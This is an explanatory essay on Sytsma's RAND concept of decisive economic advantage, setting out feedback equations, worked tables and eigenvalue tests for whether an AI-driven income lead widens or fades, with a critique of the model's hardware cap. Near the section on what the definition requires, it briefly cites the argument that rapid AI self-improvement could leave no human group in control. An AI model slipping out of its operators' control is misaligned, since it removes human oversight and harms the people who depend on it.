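# Decisive Economic Advantage in AI and How to Tell Whether a Lead Will Widen or Fade

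## What it means for a lead to reinforce itself

A decisive economic advantage (DEA) is a state of competition between two economies in which the leader's head start in advanced artificial intelligence reinforces itself, so that the income gap widens and the follower becomes less and less able to close it. Sytsma (2026) introduced the term in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report from the American research organisation RAND, to make a long-running disagreement testable. Some people expect a lead in AI to fade, as leads in most technologies have, while others expect it to compound.

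The case that a lead will erode is that a country that falls behind can invest, copy, hire and buy, so the only real uncertainty is how long it takes to catch up. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, summarised this position in order to dispute it: progress will be continuous and spread over many projects, trade and theft will carry it between them, and coalitions will form against the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, point to two shortcuts specific to AI. One is distillation, in which a laggard trains its own model on the answers of a better one. The other is the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained system, which they think AI companies cannot yet protect from a determined state. Recent events seem to fit this view. In a companion essay, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*,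 Sytsma recalls that in January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, working under American export controls, released a model that appeared to match the best American systems at a fraction of the cost.

A sufficiently capable AI system could help its owner extend a lead. It may speed up the development of better AI, its wide use may yield experience that improves the technology, and the income it brings may pay for more computing hardware. If these effects are strong enough, the lead reinforces itself. Competitors still imitate the leader, but to catch up they must improve faster than the leader does.

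A government that mistakes a passing lead for a self-reinforcing one will overreact, and one that makes the opposite mistake will find out late. The two kinds of lead are easy to confuse in practice. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises on how the United States should respond to the arrival of very advanced AI. Participants who thought the technology granted a first-mover advantage advocated a more aggressive response, which would mean bypassing the government's usual processes. But a first-mover advantage is a kind of lead that may well fade.

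### Being ahead and pulling away

A first-mover advantage is an early, temporary lead in AI capability, infrastructure or deployment (the extent to which an economy has put AI to productive use). Sytsma treats it as a push from outside the system. For some months the leader has, for example, better research organisations, easier regulation or a firmer hold on supply chains, and then the push fades. What happens next depends on how the two economies respond to the gap it leaves.

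Sytsma defines a decisive economic advantage (DEA) as a competitive regime in which feedback inside the economic system makes the initial lead self-reinforcing. The resulting gaps in productivity and income loosen the leader's constraints and tighten the follower's until, barring large outside shocks, no policy available to the follower can restore the balance on a timescale that matters for strategy. A regime is the set of feedback strengths that determines whether gaps shrink (a convergent regime) or grow (a divergent one). The size of a lead is therefore a poor guide, on its own, to whether it will become a DEA. A 5% lead may be the beginning of one if the regime is divergent, whereas a sevenfold lead in a convergent regime is only a large first-mover advantage.

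The name echoes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's older and more drastic idea of a decisive strategic advantage (DSA). His 2014 book *Superintelligence* describes a DSA as a superiority in technology and other respects sufficient to enable its holder "to achieve complete world domination". A DSA is a position of power, typically military or geopolitical, whereas a DEA is a pattern of growth. Sytsma allows that a DSA may produce a DEA, and Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* explores the opposite route, in which the leading country acquires a DSA through economic growth and without aggression. But a DEA can also begin from much more modest conditions, and in Sytsma's account, whether it would ever turn into political or military dominance depends on institutions, deterrence and strategic choice.

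The technology at issue is artificial general intelligence (AGI), a term with many definitions. Sytsma uses an economic one, in which AGI is a perfect substitute for human labour in production. An economy's effective labour is then its people plus its AI systems, with each unit of AI worth a fixed number of workers, however many units the economy already has. Ordinarily, when the workforce is fixed, each additional machine adds less than the one before because there are only so many people to use it. If machines can also be the workers, this limit no longer applies.

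Sytsma describes perfect substitution between human and AI labour as a limiting case that overstates what current AI can do. An appendix to the report treats them as imperfect substitutes instead. In that case, as long as people remain important to production, extra AI has diminishing effects and every feedback that runs through deployment is weaker. A DEA remains possible, though its timing would probably differ.

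### One gap over twenty years

A single equation is enough to show the difference between the regimes. Take income as the quantity to compare, and define the gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's income divided by the follower's. Parity gives a gap of zero, and a ratio of 1.5 gives 0.405. The logarithm is convenient because the yearly change in the gap is then the leader's growth rate minus the follower's. Now suppose that this difference in growth depends on the gap itself:

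change in the gap per year = λ × gap

which has the solution

gap after t years = starting gap × e^(λt)

The coefficient λ (lambda) is the net strength of everything that responds to the lead. It is negative when imitation and catch-up outweigh reinforcement, and positive when reinforcement outweighs them. Sytsma's full model has several gaps and several coefficients. For the technology gap, he gives −0.14 as an example, which means that the gap, left to itself, halves about every five years. The table applies −0.14 to income instead, compares it with +0.14, and adds a case in which the leader grows two percentage points a year faster for reasons unrelated to the gap. The starting ratio is 1.5 in every case.

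| Leader's income ÷ follower's | Start | 5 years | 10 years | 15 years | 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = −0.14 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.05 | 1.02 |
| Constant difference of 2 points a year | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| λ = +0.14 | 1.5 | 2.3 | 5.2 | 27 | about 790 |

The lead almost vanishes after twenty years if λ is −0.14, but becomes implausibly large if λ is +0.14. Most of that increase comes late because the leader's growth premium rises with the gap, from 5.7 points a year at the start to 23 after ten years and 93 after twenty. A linear equation of this kind is at best an approximation near the starting point, so the last figure should not be read as a forecast. Sytsma notes that if catch-up forces grew stronger as the gap widened, the gap could level off at a very large but finite size instead of growing forever.

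The constant-difference row most often causes confusion, because the ratio rises every year even though the leader is not pulling away because of its lead. If whatever supplies the two extra points of growth were removed, both economies would grow at the same rate and keep their relative sizes. With λ at +0.14, the gap now produces the growth difference by itself, so removing the original cause of the lead changes nothing.

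Telling a self-reinforcing lead from a constant growth difference is harder with real data than the table suggests. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth* reports that Britain's income per head was roughly five times Mali's in 1800 and is roughly 25 times Mali's today, although the technology of the Industrial Revolution did eventually spread. A constant growth difference of about 0.8 points a year over two centuries would produce those figures, but so would a self-reinforcing gap with λ at about 0.0035. Two observations of the ratio cannot separate these explanations; that requires checking whether the growth difference itself increased as the gap did. Such an increase is hard to detect over a few years. If the constant difference in the table had been 5.7 points a year, equal to the opening premium in the self-reinforcing case, the ratio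 after five years would have been 2.0 in the constant case and 2.3 in the self-reinforcing one. Ordinary errors in comparing national incomes could easily hide that difference.

### Why a capability score cannot settle the matter

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that the advantage AI gives a country depends on how far ahead of its rivals it is, and they doubt that reaching any single level of capability would be decisive. If AI passes through numbered levels of capability, they write, a country at level 30 might dominate one stuck at level 15 but not one at level 29. On this account, theft, distillation and sabotage by the follower become much more important because they can change the distance between the two. Much of the discussion about AI and power focuses instead on a threshold that gives victory to whoever reaches it. In March 2025, for example, Jim Mitre of RAND told the US Senate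 Armed Services Committee that AGI might give a first-mover advantage through "the sudden emergence of a decisive wonder weapon", as The Washington Times (2025) reported.

Sytsma also asks whether the gap will grow or shrink. Every row of the table begins at the same ratio, and a given gap in capability can likewise precede convergence or divergence. The outcome depends on how quickly the follower copies, how much the leader learns from use and how much of its extra income it spends on hardware. A test of the best model measures none of these. In the companion essay, *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reads the DeepSeek episode more cautiously than those who took it as proof of convergence, because efficiency gains that close a gap in capability do not necessarily close a gap in deployment, and they do not build data centres. Two countries could have equally good models while the economic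 gap between them grows.

Capability is also harder to measure than a ranking of models implies, because a model's score can depend on the harness, the software that connects it to a test. On a single day in September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% on a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments in a harness common to all providers, and 99.9% in one that used OpenAI's own features for managing context.

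Some capability thresholds may matter because crossing them could turn a fading lead into a widening one. Automated AI research is the most obvious example. While people do the research, they carry ideas between laboratories, and a lead in AI gives its owner only modest help with the next advance. Once AI systems do the research, a better system may produce a still better one sooner, and λ could turn from negative to positive. Diffusion might weaken at the same time. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that under fully automated research, no humans would hold the sensitive knowledge, human spies would have no role to fill, and a developer deep into the process would be much harder to hack.

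The one-variable example shows how misleading the years before such a switch could be. If λ is −0.14 for ten years and +0.14 after that, the ratio first falls from 1.5 to 1.1, and an observer in year ten has a decade of evidence that leads in AI fade. The ratio returns to 1.5 by year twenty and, if nothing else intervenes, is near 790 by year forty.

The reply is serious, and Sytsma's model does not really answer it. The model allows for technology that improves itself, but it holds the strength of each feedback constant within a run, so no capability milestone can alter it partway through. Sytsma concedes that in reality some of these strengths might rise as systems become more sophisticated. Even so, the reply does not restore the threshold to its old role. Automated research would matter through its effect on λ, which depends on how much of the speed-up stays with the leader. If the follower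 obtains the same tools soon afterwards, by purchase, imitation or theft, the sign of λ may not change at all. The milestone is therefore a reason to re-examine the feedbacks, but it does not by itself show whether the lead will widen.

### What the definition requires

Sytsma's verbal definition requires that the lead reinforce itself, that the follower lose the ability to respond, and that both happen within a period that matters. A lead can meet some of these requirements without meeting the others.

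Self-reinforcement is the requirement that the mathematics captures. In the one-variable case it means that λ is positive, and Sytsma's formal criterion for the full system is a version of the same condition. A lead can meet this condition and still grow too slowly to matter much strategically. With λ at +0.01, a ratio of 1.5 grows to only about 1.6 in twenty years, which still counts as divergence in the formal sense.

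Whether the follower is constrained is a separate question. A rich and well-organised follower may have plenty of room to act while the gap grows, and a poor one may have very little even if the leader's growth does not depend on its lead. The equation cannot show how constrained the follower is, because it does not include what the follower could afford or would be willing to do. Sytsma uses the term DEA loosely. Under Sytsma's definition, the follower's feasible policies cannot restore the balance, yet the report also finds that followers can delay or avoid some DEAs by intervening. Strictly, an advantage that the follower can avoid is not a DEA. In practice, Sytsma applies the label to any divergent regime and then examines how much the follower can still do about it.

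The definition doesn't fix a timescale, so anyone who applies the concept has to choose one, and the choice can decide the answer. If λ is +0.14, the gap doubles in five years, which is slow for a technology company but quick for a government that has to build power stations. The simulations cover twenty years, and Sytsma singles out the runs in which the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's in that time, but presents that figure as a marker of severity, not part of the definition.

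The report is inconsistent about whether a DEA is permanent. According to its preface, falling behind becomes "essentially permanent" once these dynamics take hold. According to its fifth chapter, a DEA is not a claim about "absorbing or permanent" outcomes, and regimes can shift. The fifth chapter's account is the better one because it fits both the definition, which makes an exception for large shocks, and the arithmetic. The gap never closes by itself while λ is positive, but λ can turn negative, so a DEA lasts only as long as its regime. If λ is +0.14 for ten years and −0.14 for the next ten, a ratio that starts at 1.5 climbs to 5.2 and then falls back to 1.5.

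Sytsma also does not predict when AGI will arrive or who will build it, claim that a DEA is inevitable or an intelligence explosion likely, recommend any national policy, or judge whether a world with one dominant economy would be better than one of continued rivalry. Sytsma does assume that AGI systems work reliably and stay under their operators' control. The assumption of control sets aside an objection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a rapid feedback of AI improving AI, which could carry a leader furthest ahead, also raises the risk that no human group remains in charge of the result. If that happened, the income gap might widen just as the equation describes without giving the leader any real advantage.

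## Choose what to compare and write down what moves it

Sytsma splits the lead into gaps in technology, deployment, computing hardware and ordinary capital, and gives each gap its own equation. This separates the forces that widen the lead from those that close it, which the single coefficient λ cannot do. A production function, a formula that calculates an economy's output from its inputs, then relates these gaps to income.

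### From inputs to an income gap

The production function is

Y = K^α × (X × L)^(1−α)

Y is output, X is the quality of technology, and K is capital such as buildings, vehicles and factory machines, excluding AI hardware. L is effective labour, H + ηA, where H is the number of people, A is the number of AI systems and η (eta) is the number of workers each system is worth. The exponent α (alpha) is the share of income that goes to capital, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a model of labour markets in developing countries, also combines capital and labour in this form, which economists call Cobb-Douglas. It does so because the form keeps capital's share of income constant, as long-run data from most economies suggest it should be. Any substitution between AI and workers then happens within L.

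Dividing by the number of people, taking logarithms and subtracting the follower's figure from the leader's gives the income gap:

Δy = αΔκ + (1−α)(Δx + Δz)

Δy is the gap in income per person, Δκ (kappa) the gap in capital per person, Δx the gap in the quality of technology, and Δz the gap in deployment. Deployment here means effective labour per person, 1 + ηa, where a is the number of AI systems per person.

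A deployment ratio of 2 therefore means the leader has more than twice as many AI systems per person as the follower. Suppose each system is worth one worker. If the follower has one system per person, its effective labour is 2 per person, and the leader needs three systems per person to reach 4. If the follower has only one system for every ten people, the leader needs twelve times as many per person to double the follower's effective labour. The deployment ratio comes close to the ratio of AI systems per person only when AI labour far exceeds human labour.

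All the gaps in income and capital are per person, but an economy's capacity to buy chips or build power stations depends on its total income. If the leader has four times the follower's income per person but the follower has four times the population, the two economies are the same size. As long as the ratio of the two populations stays constant, measuring per person rather than in total changes what a given ratio means but not whether the gap grows.

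For example, a technology ratio of 1.5 and a deployment ratio of 2 have logarithms of 0.405 and 0.693, which add up to 1.099. If both economies still have the same capital per person, Δκ is zero, the income gap is 0.7 × 1.099 = 0.769, and the leader's income is about 2.2 times the follower's. Once the leader has three times the capital per person, the gap is the full 1.099 and the income ratio is 3.

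### How quickly capital follows

Sytsma runs the model under two assumptions about how fast the leader acquires that extra capital. Under fast adjustment, investors add capital until its return equals its cost, which is the interest rate plus depreciation. Better technology and wider deployment raise the return, so capital per person rises in proportion to both, and the income gap simplifies to Δy = Δx + Δz.

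This simple result holds only if capital costs the same in both economies. Sytsma treats equal costs as a benchmark, not a description of rival blocs. A difference in cost adds a constant to the gap. If capital had to earn 12% a year in the follower's economy and 10% in the leader's, the income ratio in the example would be 3.2 instead of 3.

Under slow adjustment, each economy saves a fixed share of its income and capital wears out at a yearly rate δ (delta). If both have the same savings rate, the capital gap moves gradually towards the income gap:

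change in Δκ per year = δ × (Δy − Δκ)

If δ is 10% and the technology and deployment ratios stay at 1.5 and 2, the income ratio starts at 2.2, reaches 2.5 after ten years and 2.8 after twenty, and approaches 3. Faster depreciation would speed this up, because an economy that replaces its capital more often can resize it sooner. Slow adjustment gives the follower some time to catch up in technology before capital enlarges the leader's advantage. Sytsma expects real economies to fall between the two cases.

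### What moves each gap

The core of the model is a set of three equations for technology, deployment and hardware:

change in Δx per year = φ + λx × Δx + β × (effective Δz)

change in Δz per year = ξ + ρ × Δx + λz × Δz − τ × (Δz − Δh, if positive)

change in Δh per year = ψ + μ × Δy + λh × Δh

Δh is the gap in hardware capacity, meaning chips, data centres and the energy to run them. Δz is now the gap in intended deployment, which is what each economy would run if hardware were no obstacle. The effective deployment gap is the smaller of Δz and Δh. Only effective deployment yields experience, on the reasoning that developers learn from systems that people actually use.

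The terms φ, ξ and ψ (phi, xi and psi) represent the temporary head start. Sytsma's table of parameters describes them as initial values of the gaps, but in the equations and text they are yearly rates. If φ is 0.5 for a year and nothing else changes the technology ratio, the ratio rises from 1 to about 1.65.

The coefficient λx is the effect of the technology gap on its own growth. Diffusion, the spread of technology to the follower, makes it more negative, and frontier feedback, in which better AI speeds up the making of better AI, makes it more positive. Because λx combines both effects, a value of −0.04 could mean slow diffusion with no frontier feedback, or diffusion of −0.14 offset by frontier feedback of +0.10. In the second case, a leader that stopped diffusion would turn a fading lead into a widening one. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of agreements to restrain AI development,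 treats the two effects separately. Its follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, which closes a fixed fraction of the capability gap each month. Sytsma's example of −0.14 a year corresponds to about 1.2% a month, although the gap in *Agreements Have a Clock* is a difference in levels, not a logarithm.

The remaining coefficients link the gaps or shrink them. β (beta) measures how strongly wider use improves the technology through learning from deployment, and ρ (rho) measures how strongly better, cheaper and more reliable technology encourages wider use. A deployment lead fades at the rate λz as the leader's market fills up and the follower imitates, licenses or builds the supporting businesses. The hardware throttle τ (tau) reduces intended deployment whenever the intended deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap. Income pays for hardware at the rate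 μ (mu), and a hardware lead fades at the rate λh as the follower builds its own capacity and supply chains spread.

The table applies the equations to the running example, with a technology ratio of 1.5 and an intended deployment ratio of 2. In this example, capital adjusts fast and the head start is over. The strengths are illustrative: λx is −0.14, β is 0.2, ρ is 0.4, λz and λh are −0.2, τ is 0.5 and μ is 0.05. Each figure is the number of percentage points a year that a term adds to or subtracts from the leader's growth advantage in that quantity, rounded to one decimal place.

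| Term | Hardware ratio 2.5 (ample) | Hardware ratio 1.5 (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| Technology: diffusion (λx) | −5.7 | −5.7 |
| Technology: learning from deployment (β) | +13.9 | +8.1 |
| **Technology gap, net** | **+8.2** | **+2.4** |
| Deployment: better technology (ρ) | +16.2 | +16.2 |
| Deployment: saturation and imitation (λz) | −13.9 | −13.9 |
| Deployment: hardware throttle (τ) | 0 | −14.4 |
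| **Intended deployment gap, net** | **+2.4** | **−12.0** |
| Hardware: income (μ) | +5.5 | +4.1 |
| Hardware: erosion of the lead (λh) | −18.3 | −8.1 |
| **Hardware gap, net** | **−12.8** | **−4.1** |

In both columns the technology gap widens even though technology is spreading to the follower, because the leader learns from use faster than the follower copies. The conditions in the left-hand column last only about a year and a half. The hardware gap is shrinking while the intended deployment gap grows, and once the two gaps are equal, hardware begins to limit deployment. A run of the model can therefore move from ample hardware to limiting hardware, or back, without any outside event.

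Sytsma leaves out any direct link between technology and hardware because it would be hard to separate from the links through deployment and income. In Sytsma's model, hardware can therefore improve AI only when people put it to productive use. But developers also use large amounts of computing to train systems and run experiments. In *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025), this is the main way hardware drives progress. Once AI can do all the scientific work that progress depends on, the growth of computing resources determines the pace of technological progress. A direct link like this would make a hardware lead more valuable than it is in Sytsma's equations.

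### Three loops through the equations

Frontier feedback depends only on the technology equation. If λx is +0.1, a technology ratio of 1.5 adds about four percentage points a year to the leader's advantage in technological growth, and this addition grows with the gap. The larger gap also raises income directly and widens deployment through ρ, but the feedback would continue without either effect.

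In the development flywheel, deployment improves technology through β, and better technology permits more deployment through ρ. Suppose hardware is ample, the strengths are those in the table, and the intended deployment gap is 0.1 larger than it would otherwise have been. Over a year, learning from the extra deployment adds 0.02 to the technology gap, which then adds 0.008 a year to the deployment gap. Saturation and imitation remove about 0.02 of the extra deployment over the same year. The flywheel therefore adds less deployment in the first year than decay removes, but the improvement in technology lasts and keeps adding to deployment. In the long run, the flywheel outpaces decay if the product of β and ρ is greater than the product of the two decay rates, λx and λz.

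The hardware-reinvestment loop starts only when hardware limits deployment. Higher income then pays for more hardware (μ), which allows more of the intended deployment, and that raises income again. The added deployment also generates learning (β), which improves the technology and raises income further. In the companion essay, Sytsma notes that this loop can sustain itself even if the technology spreads fairly freely, because the leader builds infrastructure faster than its rivals can respond.

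The coefficient ρ has no part in the hardware loop, although Sytsma mentions it there when discussing the simulations. While hardware is the binding constraint, better technology only increases the deployment that the leader wants. According to the appendix, this intended deployment then has no effect on technology, hardware or income. It only keeps demand above the cap, so that hardware continues to bind.

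When hardware is ample, income still widens the hardware gap, but the extra capacity sits unused and affects nothing else until deployment catches up. A large hardware lead may therefore contribute nothing for years and then suddenly become important.

### The hardware cap compares the wrong things

Sytsma justifies the cap by observing that the amount of AI an economy can run is the smaller of its demand for AI and the amount its hardware supports. That is reasonable for one economy, but the model applies the rule to the gaps between two economies. The smaller of the gap in demand and the gap in hardware capacity is not usually equal to the gap in how much AI the two economies can run.

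The following calculation is original, not taken from Sytsma's report. It measures hardware by how much effective labour per person it can support. In every row, the leader wants 4 and the follower wants 2, so the intended ratio is 2.

| Who lacks hardware | Leader's hardware supports | Follower's hardware supports | Hardware ratio | Deployment ratio in the model | Actual deployment ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
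| Neither | 5 | 4 | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2 |
| Only the leader | 3 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Only the follower | 5 | 1.25 | 4 | 2 | 3.2 |
| Both | 3 | 1.8 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |

The most serious error is in the row where only the follower lacks hardware. The leader deploys all it wants, while the follower deploys 1.25 instead of 2, so the actual deployment ratio is 3.2. The model treats hardware as ample because the hardware ratio of 4 exceeds the intended deployment ratio of 2, so it keeps the effective ratio at 2. With a technology ratio of 1.5 and fast capital, the model gives an income ratio of 3 instead of 4.8. It also understates learning. With β at 0.2, deployment should add 23 percentage points a year to the technology gap instead of 14.

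This is the situation of a follower that cannot buy enough advanced chips. If the leader bans chip exports when hardware is not binding in the model, the hardware gap grows but deployment and income do not change. The equations cannot represent the follower's shortage because hardware can never push the effective gap above the intended one.

The model can understate the leader's actual deployment lead but never overstate it, because it uses the smaller of the intended gap and the hardware gap. If the leader deploys all it intends to, the actual gap is at least the intended gap, because the follower cannot deploy more than it intends to. If hardware limits the leader, the actual gap is at least the hardware gap, because the follower cannot run more than its own hardware supports. It is less clear whether the model also understates how often leads widen, since correcting the cap would change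 which feedbacks are active at a given moment. A correction would have to track each economy's intended deployment and hardware separately, and the model would lose much of its simplicity.

### Can AI replace people in every task?

Restrepo makes the best argument for treating AI as a perfect substitute for people, as in the sum H + ηA. He distinguishes supplementary work, which can stay fixed while the economy grows, from bottleneck work, which cannot. He assumes that AI can do every task given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit.

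Suppose AI then did only some of the bottleneck tasks and people did the rest. Output of the AI tasks would keep growing while output of the human tasks stayed flat, so additional computing power would become more valuable in the human tasks. An efficient economy would therefore move computing power into them until AI was active in every bottleneck. After that, a worker contributes as much as the computing power that would replace the worker, and the contributions of workers and computing power add together. Restrepo shows that this happens whatever production function the economy starts with.

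*Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026) derives the same sum from a production function like Sytsma's by making substitution progressively easier. This shows what perfect substitution looks like but gives no reason to expect it. Restrepo does give a reason, but that result concerns the long run, after AI has taken over all the bottlenecks, while Sytsma applies the sum from the first day of a twenty-year simulation.

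Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, dispute how soon that state will arrive. They agree that machines and people can be perfect substitutes within a single task, but they regard tasks as weak links, so unlimited output of some is of little use while others remain scarce. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a computer that can invert a matrix almost instantly while a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

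The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input replaces another. It is infinite for perfect substitutes and below 1 for weak links. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 for substitution between tasks. They cite estimates for capital and labour that range from about 0.3 to 0.7, and argue that these set an upper limit on the elasticity between tasks. They also point out that computers' share of income in American private business fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. One would expect such a fall if scarce inputs still limited how much the extra computing power could add to output.

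Their equations imply a limit on how much partial automation can raise output per worker. If people are equally productive in all tasks and machines become infinitely productive in half of them, output per worker rises by a factor of about 2.7, even after everyone moves to the remaining half. If machines become infinitely productive in 90% of tasks, the factor is 27. Two economies with the same share of automated tasks would face the same limit, and the leader would gain very little income from adding more AI.

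Sytsma's Appendix B replaces the simple sum with a formula for imperfect substitution:

effective labour per person = (1 + (ηa)^ε)^(1/ε), where ε = (σ − 1)/σ

When σ is infinite, ε is 1 and the formula returns the original sum. The table shows the percentage increase in effective labour from 1% more AI. Its last row applies Jones and Tonetti's elasticity between tasks, though the appendix does not.

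| AI labour for each unit of human labour (ηa) | 1 | 9 | 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect substitutes | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| σ = 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| σ = 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.006 | below 0.001 |

Sytsma concludes that the feedbacks through deployment are weaker while people still matter but regain their strength as AI comes to dominate. This is true in the row for σ = 2 and for any other elasticity above 1, which is the range the appendix covers. If the elasticity is below 1, the result reverses, and additional AI becomes almost worthless as AI accumulates. The flywheel would still improve technology, but the income that finances hardware would hardly respond to deployment.

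The last row probably exaggerates the problem, because the figure of 0.3 applies while the set of automated tasks stays the same. As Jones and Tonetti note, substitution across the whole economy is easier when machines can take over new tasks. The dispute is therefore mainly about timing. If AI really can do every task, as Sytsma's definition of AGI requires, the simple sum is a defensible approximation. For a lead in today's AI, or in any AI that still depends on people for some essential tasks, the sum overstates how much income deployment produces.

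### One good, fixed savings and no trade

The model's economies produce a single good, so the whole comparison can be expressed as one income ratio, without modelling the prices of different products. Sytsma acknowledges that AI may suit some industries much better than others, and that a shift of production towards those industries could widen or narrow the gap. Prices could matter a good deal here, because if the leader greatly increases its output of AI services and their price collapses, as the price of computing has, its income will rise by less than that output.

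Fixed savings rates also keep the mathematics manageable. In a complete model, households would decide how much to save, and Sytsma notes that AI could lead workers worried about their jobs to save more and people who had become rich to save less. The assumption also prevents the follower from responding by saving more. In the running example with slow capital, a follower that saved twice as large a share of its income as the leader would eventually reduce the income ratio from 3 to about 2.2. The equations also do not subtract spending on AI hardware from the savings that pay for ordinary capital, so neither economy has to choose between data centres and factories.

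The absence of trade from Sytsma's model matters most for deployment. Diffusion and imitation appear in λx and λz, but Sytsma does not model the trade, foreign investment or migration that might cause them. *Occupational Tasks, Automation, and Economic Growth* (2025) describes a country that has no AI infrastructure of its own, such as data centres, but whose firms use a web interface to access a language model run abroad. AI's effectiveness in that country approaches the global frontier over time. Sytsma's follower cannot rely on foreign infrastructure in this way, because its deployment depends on its own hardware.

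Leaving trade out is a fair approximation if the two economies are rivals that restrict each other's technology. If they do trade, renting the leader's AI would help the follower's firms, but the payments would go to the leader, whose developers might also gain experience from serving those firms. Sytsma adds that imports could reduce the follower's incentive to develop its own systems. Trade might therefore narrow the gap in deployment while widening the gap in technology, and the follower would depend on a supplier that could cut it off.

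## Test whether the gaps shrink or grow

The equations for technology, deployment and hardware feed into one another, so no single coefficient shows whether a lead will last. Sytsma uses linear algebra to combine the coefficients into one growth rate for the period after the head start has faded, when φ, ξ and ψ are zero and only the feedbacks remain.

### One growth rate from two linked gaps

With ample hardware and fast capital, two equations decide the outcome:

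change in Δx per year = λx × Δx + β × Δz

change in Δz per year = ρ × Δx + λz × Δz

In one of Sytsma's examples, λx and λz are −0.2, and β and ρ are 0.9. If the technology and deployment gaps are equal, each loses 0.2 of its own size a year and gains 0.9 of the other's, so both grow at a rate of 0.7 a year and stay equal. If the leader is as far behind in deployment as it is ahead in technology, each gap pulls the other towards zero, and both shrink at a rate of 1.1 a year.

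The rates +0.70 and −1.10 are the eigenvalues of this system. An eigenvalue is the rate at which a particular combination of gaps grows or shrinks without changing its proportions. Every starting position is a mixture of such combinations. For example, a technology gap of 0.4 with no deployment gap is an equal pair (0.2 and 0.2) plus an opposed pair (0.2 and −0.2). After two years the equal pair has grown to 0.81 each and the opposed pair has shrunk to 0.02, so the technology gap is 0.83 and the deployment gap is 0.79. By then, the fact that the lead began in technology alone has little effect. From that point, both gaps change at approximately the rate given by the largest eigenvalue, called the dominant eigenvalue, and the lead widens if that eigenvalue is positive.

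Two simpler quantities reveal the signs of the eigenvalues. The trace is the sum of each gap's effect on itself, λx + λz, and it equals the sum of the eigenvalues. The determinant, λxλz − βρ, equals their product. In the example the trace is −0.4 and the determinant is −0.77. A negative determinant means that one eigenvalue is positive and the other negative, so the gaps diverge. If the determinant is positive, both eigenvalues have the same sign, and the sign of the trace shows which. The dominant eigenvalue itself is

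½ × (trace + √(trace² − 4 × determinant))

### With ample hardware, the flywheel decides

The determinant is negative when

βρ > λxλz

This is Sytsma's test for the development flywheel. It assumes that β and ρ are zero or positive and that λx and λz are negative, which makes the right-hand side positive.

Dividing both sides by λxλz shows why the test takes this form. Suppose the deployment gap stayed at 0.1. The technology gap would rise until diffusion removed as much each year as learning added, and would stop at 0.1 × β ÷ |λx|, where |λx| is λx without its minus sign. A technology gap of that size would then support a deployment gap ρ ÷ |λz| times as large. In the running example, with λx at −0.14, β at 0.2, ρ at 0.4 and λz at −0.2, the original deployment gap of 0.1 leads to a technology gap of 0.14 and then a deployment gap of 0.29. The new deployment gap is almost three times the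 original, so the two gaps widen each other. If it were less than 0.1, the lead would fade.

Models of overall AI progress have the same kind of threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) calculates the strength of each feedback loop by multiplying the strengths of its links, then adds up the loops. Progress accelerates by itself if the total exceeds one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) divides the boost that better AI gives to later research by the rate at which further progress becomes harder, and its threshold is also one.

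If frontier feedback makes λx positive, the lead widens even without the flywheel. Sytsma links this case to the trace condition, λx + λz < 0, but that condition can hold even when λx is positive. For example, if λx is 0.05 and λz is −0.2, the trace is −0.15 and the lead still widens. The determinant condition fails in this case because λxλz is negative and βρ cannot be. When hardware is ample and λz is negative, the determinant condition is enough on its own.

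### With scarce hardware, reinvestment decides

When hardware limits deployment, the hardware gap takes the place of the deployment gap, and intended deployment drops out of the test. With fast capital, the income gap is Δx + Δh, and the equations that matter are

change in Δx per year = λx × Δx + β × Δh

change in Δh per year = μ × Δx + (λh + μ) × Δh

The coefficient μ appears twice because a hardware lead raises income directly, through the deployment it permits, and part of that income buys more hardware. The determinant is negative, and the lead widens, when

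βμ > λx(λh + μ)

The test assumes that λx and λh + μ are both negative. If either is positive, the corresponding gap grows on its own and the lead widens whatever the other coefficients are. If both are positive, their product may exceed βμ, so the inequality can fail even though the gaps are diverging. The trace condition, λx + λh + μ < 0, is needed to rule out that case. Sytsma also requires τ to exceed λz, but this always holds when τ is positive and λz is negative.

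The inequality is easier to interpret after some rearranging:

μ × (1 + β ÷ |λx|) > |λh|

One unit of hardware lead raises the income gap by one unit through deployment, and eventually by another β ÷ |λx| units through better technology. The economy reinvests this income at the rate μ. The lead widens if this reinvestment exceeds the rate at which the lead erodes, |λh|.

This also shows how fast technology can spread before the loop fails. In the example with β at 0.9, λh at −0.2 and μ at 0.1, the lead widens unless diffusion alone would halve the technology gap in about nine months or less. If β is 0.2 instead, diffusion that halves the gap in about three and a half years is enough to stop the lead from widening. The loop therefore keeps working under fairly fast diffusion only when learning from deployment is strong or reinvestment alone almost offsets the erosion of hardware.

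In the running example, the dominant eigenvalue is +0.11 with ample hardware, so the lead would widen in the long run, and −0.04 with scarce hardware, so it would fade. Hardware becomes scarce after about a year and a half, so the lead eventually fades, with a half-life of about 15 years. Even so, the technology gap was still widening after hardware had become scarce. A gap can widen for some time while the different gaps settle into their long-run proportions, so a few years of widening is poor evidence of divergence.

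### Slow capital changes the pace

Sytsma examines four cases, which combine fast or slow capital with ample or scarce hardware. The table gives the test for each case when λx and λh + μ are both negative.

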